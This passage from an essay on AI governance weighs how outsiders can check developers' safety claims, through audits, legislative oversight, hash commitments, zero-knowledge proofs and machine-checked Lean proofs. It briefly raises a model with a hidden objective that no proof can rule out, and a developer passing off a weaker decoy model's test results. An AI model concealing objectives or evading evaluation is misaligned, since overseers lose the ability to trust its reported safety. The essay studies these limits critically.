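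However, METR could not show readers most of its reasons. *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (METR, 2026) says at the start that Anthropic redacted most of the evidence METR had found most informative. Anthropic said it aimed to remove information "that could accelerate other AI developers". That is partly a safety reason, since Anthropic was worried about AI development going too fast, but the redactions also protect Anthropic's lead. METR published a table of the important evidence it could and could not discuss, so readers know roughly what is missing. They still have to trust METR's interpretation of the missing evidence, and METR says that much of the evidence had several plausible interpretations.

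### Who checks the checker

After Enron collapsed, Congress created the Public Company Accounting Oversight Board in 2002 to inspect the firms that audit listed companies. Brundage and colleagues want a similar "auditor of auditors" for AI, a non-profit body with government-approved standards and the power to withdraw an auditor's accreditation.

There is some evidence that such inspections help. For years, several countries did not let the American board inspect local auditors of companies listed in the United States. Phillip Lamoreaux (2016) compared auditors the board could inspect with those it could not, and found that the first group was more likely to warn that a client might fail and to report serious weaknesses in its controls. The countries differed in other ways too, so inspection may not explain the whole gap.

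In nearly half of the audits the board reviewed in 2023, its staff found that the auditor had not gathered enough evidence to support its opinion on some point. The board picks many audits because they look risky, so the rate for all audits is probably lower. Inspectors can fail too. Between 2015 and 2017, current and former board staff helped people at the accounting firm KPMG obtain secret lists of which KPMG audits the board planned to inspect. KPMG paid $50 million in 2019 to settle charges over this and over cheating on training exams.

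Adding another inspector above the board would raise the same question about that inspector. Cotra (2026), who works at METR, suggests a better solution in *Evidence about risk should be transparent*, which is for evaluators to publish as much of their evidence as they can. Outside scientists would still have to trust that an evaluator was not lying, but they could form their own view on the difficult scientific judgements. They could also see which evaluators were competent and which were too friendly. Cotra admits that secrets and limited time will always leave gaps, and the redactions at Anthropic six weeks later left a large one.

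Cotra also doubts that "verification" is the right word for much of this work. Developers' claims about losing control of AI are often too vague for anyone to confirm or refute, and scientists have no settled methods for testing them. Cotra thinks outside investigators should mostly produce new evidence. This criticism applies less to Tarn's claim about its filters, because an auditor can count how many dangerous requests get through.

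An audit is verification for the auditor who carries it out. Ana does not see the checks, so for her "the auditor approved it" is one more claim that somebody has to justify. But she can investigate this claim more easily than the original safety claim. She cannot judge a virology test, but she can find out who chose the auditor, who paid, what access the company refused, and whether the auditor has ever failed a company. A regulator could give her even better evidence by secretly arranging for some developers to leave a known fault in a test system, then publishing how often each auditor found these faults.

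This still doesn't give Ana accessible knowledge about the filters, because she would read the same approval even if Tarn and a careful auditor had both missed a leak.

### Representatives and the power to replace overseers

An auditor can tell Ana how large the risk is but was not elected to accept it for her. When secrecy is necessary, Lazar therefore proposes that the powerful explain themselves to the public's representatives in a secure setting. Lazar considers power legitimate only if people can challenge it, directly or through representatives, and can ultimately replace those who hold it. A legislator who read Tarn's classified results could ask whether the remaining risk was acceptable, which is a question for the public as well as for virologists.

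Few legislators know enough to ask the right questions, and Sagar's worry about secret oversight applies to them too. Expert auditors who work for the legislature can help with the lack of knowledge. Britain's National Audit Office, for example, checks government spending on behalf of Parliament. Parliament sets the office's budget, the law gives it access to departments' documents, and only a vote of both Houses can remove its head. Departments cannot dismiss their auditor or choose a more lenient one. The office reports to a committee of members of Parliament, which questions officials in public and is by convention chaired by a member of the opposition.

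A similar office for AI would avoid several weaknesses of the current arrangements. Transluce can take a disagreement with OpenAI to the company's executives and then to the Safety and Security Committee of the OpenAI Foundation's board, which will also receive Transluce's full findings. That committee, which oversees the company's safety work, may well be fair, but neither Ana nor anyone she votes for can vote its members out.

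Overseers also need to act on what they find. Anthropic has compared METR's team to the examiners whom regulators place inside large banks, although bank examiners have legal powers that METR lacks. Even with those powers, supervisors can leave problems unresolved. According to the Federal Reserve's own review, Silicon Valley Bank had 31 unresolved supervisory warnings when it collapsed in March 2023, about three times as many as similar banks. American rules keep such warnings confidential, so depositors and voters could not ask why nobody had enforced them. An AI overseer could at least publish how many of its warnings were unresolved and for how long.

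The public also needs a chance to contest a finding before release, because replacing an overseer after a disaster would not help the people already harmed. The British and American institutes published their joint report on Claude 3.5 Sonnet four weeks after Anthropic released the model. A legislature could instead require developers to publish an audit summary a month before launch, and require auditors to answer any objections the public sends in. Most objections would probably be weak, and the delay would have drawbacks, but useful knowledge is sometimes spread among people no auditor thinks to interview. About 50,000 contractors used Anthropic's models while the biological filters were off, and any who noticed could have told an auditor who asked.

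## Proving a claim without showing the evidence

An auditor who has read Tarn's files can only tell Ana what was in them. Cryptographic methods let anyone check certain claims about a secret without seeing it. These methods could stop Tarn from lying about a test score, but they could not show that the test was good.

### Fingerprints of a hidden file

Tarn could announce a stopping score before testing, but publishing the questions as well might help an attacker. A hash commitment lets it fix both in advance and keep them secret. A hash function is a public procedure that turns any file into a short string of characters, which works like a fingerprint. Changing one comma in the file changes the whole fingerprint. With a good hash function, nobody knows a practical way to make two files with the same fingerprint, or to reconstruct a file from its fingerprint. Tarn would use one like this:

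1. It puts the test questions, the grading rules and the stopping score into one file, and adds a long random number.
2. It runs the file through the hash function and publishes the fingerprint.
3. It tests the model.
4. It shows the file to an auditor, or eventually to everyone. Anyone who has the file can compute the fingerprint again and compare.

The random number prevents guessing. If Tarn had hashed only a stopping score from 0 to 100, Ben could hash all 101 whole numbers and see which one matched.

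The fingerprint reveals nothing about the file's contents until somebody opens the file. Tarn could also publish ten fingerprints and later open only the file that suited it, so it would need to list every fingerprint and its purpose in a public register.

### Twenty rounds with two balls

A zero-knowledge proof lets Tarn prove a claim about the file without showing the file to the verifier. *Can AI Oversight Be Zero Knowledge?* (Chiesa, Guan and Yıldız, 2026) sets out three requirements for such a proof. An honest prover can nearly always convince the verifier of a true claim, a dishonest prover has only a small chance of convincing the verifier of a false one, and the verifier learns nothing about the hidden data beyond what the claim itself reveals.

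A standard classroom example shows how someone can prove a claim without showing the evidence. Suppose Ben is colour-blind, and Ana has a red ball and a green ball that look identical to him. She wants to prove to him that the balls are different colours without telling him which is which.

1. Ben holds one ball in each hand and shows them to her.
2. He puts his hands behind his back and tosses a coin. If it lands heads, he swaps the balls.
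3. He shows them again, and Ana says whether he swapped them.
4. They repeat this 20 times.

If the balls differ in colour, Ana is right every time. If they are the same colour, she has to guess, with an even chance of being right each round. The probability that she guesses right in all 20 rounds is (1/2)²⁰, or about one in a million. Ben still doesn't know which ball is red, because Ana has only told him whether he swapped them, which he already knew.

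A film of the game would not convince anyone else, since Ana and Ben could have agreed on the coin tosses beforehand. When a proof has to convince the public, the prover usually generates the challenges with a hash function, so that nobody can simply choose convenient ones.

### Drawing records at random

Random inspection is a simpler method that reveals only a little of the evidence. Suppose Tarn has 10,000 test records and has published a fingerprint of each. An inspector draws 60 at random, and Tarn has to reveal those records. If 5% of the records are faulty, each draw has a 95% chance of missing them, so the inspector finds at least one with probability 1 − 0.95⁶⁰, about 95%. With a million records and the same fault rate, 60 draws would give about the same probability.

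Inspection is much worse at finding rare faults. If only one of the 10,000 records showed a disastrous leak, a random sample of 60 would include it just 0.6% of the time. An inspector also cannot sample a record that was never made, so sampling the filter logs would not have exposed Anthropic's contractor gap.

Tarn must not be able to predict the draw either. If the inspector used the fingerprints to pick the records, Tarn could keep changing an irrelevant character until the draw missed every faulty record, which would take about 22 attempts on average. The inspector could prevent this by using a public lottery held after Tarn had published the fingerprints, or by drawing a far larger sample.

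### Google's secret circuits

In March 2026, researchers at Google and elsewhere used these methods to prove a real result without disclosing it. A large enough quantum computer could break elliptic-curve cryptography, which Bitcoin uses, but the size needed depends on the design of the attack. *Securing Elliptic Curve Cryptocurrencies against Quantum Vulnerabilities* (Babbush, Zalcman and colleagues, 2026) estimated that fewer than 500,000 physical qubits, the quantum counterpart of bits, would be enough, nearly 20 times fewer than earlier estimates.

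Google's team had published its earlier designs in full. This time it withheld the circuits, which are the detailed sequences of quantum operations, because it feared that attackers would use them. But the team also worried that figures without evidence would look unscientific and might cause needless panic about cryptocurrencies. So it wrote a public program that takes a secret circuit and does the following:

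1. It computes the circuit's fingerprint.
2. It uses the circuit's own contents to generate 9,024 test inputs.
3. It simulates the circuit on each input and checks the answer.
4. It confirms that the circuit stays within published limits on qubits and costly operations.

A software tool then produced a short proof that the program had run successfully on a circuit with that fingerprint. Anyone can check the proof without seeing the circuit.

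If the circuit gave wrong answers on more than 1% of inputs, it would pass all 9,024 tests with a probability of at most 0.99⁹⁰²⁴, or about one in 2¹³⁰. The team needed such a large margin because the test inputs came from the circuit, so a cheat could keep altering the circuit to get new inputs, as Tarn could with its 60 records. At those odds, no realistic number of attempts would be likely to succeed.

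The proof shows only that the team has an efficient circuit for one step of the attack, adding two points on the curve. The team's estimate that a prepared quantum computer could break a key in about nine minutes also relies on ordinary scientific argument and on assumptions about machines that nobody has built.

The checking program also had bugs. In April 2026 the security firm Trail of Bits forged a proof that it had circuits better than Google's on every measure, and Google's original checker accepted it (*We beat Google's zero-knowledge proof of quantum cryptanalysis*, 2026). Google fixed the bugs, which did not affect its scientific claims. Trail of Bits concluded that such proofs "redistribute trust" from the scientists to the software and the cryptographers behind it. The firm could find the bugs only because Google had published the checking code.

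The secret lasted about two months. In June, *Optimized Point Addition Circuits for Elliptic Curve Discrete Logarithms* (Schrottenloher, 2026) presented circuits that needed about 1.5% more qubits than Google's but 6.5% to 10% fewer of the resource-intensive operations. The code is public, so other researchers can examine the design as well as the result.

Craig Gidney, one of Google's authors, congratulated him and gave up on the method. In *The French have the Quantum Circuits*, Gidney (2026) writes, "We should just publish openly." He admits that the team's earlier papers had given away the main ideas. He adds that announcing a secret solution attracts people to the problem, makes the solution easier to find because people know it exists, and lets criminals know whom to threaten.

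His objections would be serious if Tarn wanted to prove that it had a model that could design a new pathogen. They matter less for a proof that a model scored badly on a virology test, because a low score gives attackers no discovery to reproduce.

### Proofs that anyone can rerun

Anthropic took the opposite approach with four papers on lattice cryptography, the basis of several post-quantum standards. Otto (2026), in *Anthropic's quantum research is a reason to pay attention*, reports that the company used unreleased Claude models for the work, which it published on 30 November. The main result is a new quantum attack on some lattice problems. (The weaknesses that Anthropic and OpenAI announced five days later are unrelated, according to Anthropic.)

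Anthropic published the proofs in Lean, a language in which a computer can check every step of a mathematical argument. The proofs are public in full, but a reader can rerun the check without following the argument, so people can rely on proofs that are too long for anyone to read. Anthropic's *Formalizing Fermat's Last Theorem* describes how Claude wrote a proof with 13 million lines and 29,500 intermediate theorems in 11 days. The theorem itself fits on one line: no positive whole numbers a, b and c satisfy aⁿ + bⁿ = cⁿ when n is a whole number greater than 2.

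Zero-knowledge proofs therefore help with secrecy, and machine-checked proofs help with complexity. Neither makes an inscrutable model easier to understand.

People still have to check that the computer verified the right statement. *Some notes about Anthropic's new results* explains that Lean proofs are very sensitive to the wording of the theorem, and that checking the wording often takes an expert. Google DeepMind's *Formal Papers*, a collection of mathematics that AI has translated into Lean, carries a similar warning. In Number 10's *AI Math Breakthroughs and the Reality of Post-Quantum Cryptography* (2026), the computer scientist Richard DeMillo applies the point to the lattice papers. He worries that enthusiasm for machine-checked proofs bypasses the human debate that makes mathematics reliable.

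The checker can fail too. Xena's *…and the proof is checked in Lean* (2026), a post on a blog by mathematicians who use Lean, notes that Lean has had a bug of the kind that can let a false proof through. It recommends further tests on any AI-written Lean code. But the same post gives some evidence in Lean's favour. About 45% of the 722 mathematics papers that OpenAI released in October 2026 came with Lean code, and none of the three it had to retract did.

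Experts also had to judge what the lattice theorems meant in practice. Anthropic had shared the results two weeks early with several members of the Cryptography Incident Review Group (CIRG). CIRG's *Initial Assessment of Anthropic's Findings on Lattice Cryptography* (2026) explains that the theorem concerns how fast an attack gets harder as a system gets bigger. Against the current standards, the new attack needs far more computation than older ones. It would take well over 2¹⁰⁰⁰ quantum operations to break even the smallest versions.

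Anthropic also said that it had found no better attack on mainstream lattice systems that would run on ordinary computers. No proof supports that statement, so it is only as reliable as the search behind it. CIRG asked AI companies to share what they had tried, what had resisted attack, and how much effort they had made. Tarn's claim that its model gives "no serious help" resembles Anthropic's statement much more than a theorem, and Ana would want the same information about it.

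### Which safety claims have the right form

Applied to Tarn, the methods give roughly these results.

| Claim | What Tarn could prove without showing the evidence |
|---|---|
| The stopping score has not changed since before the test | All of it, once an auditor opens the file |
| The model in use is the one that Tarn tested | All of it, in principle |
| This model got this score on this test | All of it, in principle, if a computer does the grading |
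| Biologists judged the model's answers harmless | Only that particular people signed those judgements |
| Tarn has reported every test it ran | Only that it reported every test it registered |
| The test measures what a real attacker could do | Nothing |
| The remaining risk is acceptable | Nothing |

Proving a claim about a large model without showing the evidence is possible in principle but takes a lot of computation. *Open Problems in Technical AI Governance* (2024) describes how users could confirm that the system answering them is the one an auditor approved, but warns that the computation required could limit this to a few critical systems.

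Secure hardware is a cheaper option. *Making AI-Assisted Grant Evaluation Auditable without Exposing the Model* (2026) describes safety tests that run inside a protected part of a computer, which issues a record of what it ran. Outsiders can use this record to verify which model was tested, under what conditions, and that nobody altered the results. They have to trust the hardware instead of the auditor.

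Claims that depend on a laboratory or a person's judgement are harder to prove without showing the evidence. Suppose a company wants to prove that a secret molecule passed a toxicity test. A buyer who wanted the laboratory to repeat the test would have to send it the molecule, and so would need to know what it was. Chiesa and colleagues prove that no zero-knowledge method can work for every claim that relies on an outside source. They also show that the laboratory or expert can solve this problem by digitally signing each answer. Tarn's biologists could sign their ratings, and Tarn could then prove that the average was below its threshold without revealing the questions or the model's answers. But a signature shows only who gave a rating, so Ana would still need to know who the biologists were and whether they deserved her trust.

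None of these methods can cover the last two rows of the table. *Agentic Witnessing* (2026) calls the distance between what cryptography can prove and what people want to know a "semantic gap". A proof can establish that a program ran, but not that a test resembles a real attack, because that is a judgement about the world. Even a flawless proof of every test score would not strengthen the claim that a model has no hidden objective.

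### When a proof misleads

Some researchers think these methods could make matters worse. In *Don't Trust the Process*, Paris, Moon and Guo (2026) examine the assumptions people make when they turn a messy governance problem into something a computer can verify. They argue that existing technical approaches contain "systematic fallacies", which create loopholes for dishonest developers and lead the public to trust a process that doesn't deserve it.

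Tarn could exploit this loophole by training a second model that knows little biology, proving that this model scored badly, and releasing the more capable one. A regulator could stop that by requiring the fingerprint of the released model, but Tarn could then choose an easy test, and no proof would reveal that. Its press release might still say that Tarn had "mathematically proved" its safety results, and few readers would ask exactly what it had proved. The word "proof" is already ambiguous in policy. *Proof of Claims and Trustworthiness* (2024), from the American government agency NTIA, suggests certification by an independent body as one way to provide "proof of claims".

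How much a proof should reassure Ana depends on why companies give false reassurances. On her earlier figures, 855 companies with safe models and 80 with unsafe ones would issue a reassurance, so she could be 91.4% confident in any one of them. Suppose, for illustration, that 10 of the 80 had lied about their scores and the other 70 had reported real scores from tests that missed the danger. Requiring a proof of the score would remove only the 10 liars, raising her confidence to 92.4%. If 70 had lied and 10 had used bad tests, it would rise to 98.8%. Anthropic's contractor gap looks like a mistake rather than a lie, so the smaller gain may be more realistic, although successful lies would be harder to find.

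The best reply to Paris and colleagues is that the usual alternatives are worse. *Show Me You Comply... Without Showing Me Anything* (2025) points out that regulators want deep transparency from companies that have models and personal data to protect. If the companies won't disclose the evidence and can't prove anything about it, the public has only their word. Even a narrow proof rules out some lies. It also gives critics an exact statement to attack, as Trail of Bits did with Google's, and developers can often repair the flaws that critics find. Paris and colleagues themselves want to reform the field by combining technical checks with non-technical ones.

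This reply is convincing only if the public claim is no broader than the proof. Google met that condition by publishing the exact statement it had proved, including the number of test inputs and the limits on the circuit's size. If Tarn likewise wrote, "The model with this fingerprint scored 41 out of 100 on the test with this fingerprint," Ana could see that the claim does not mention attackers.
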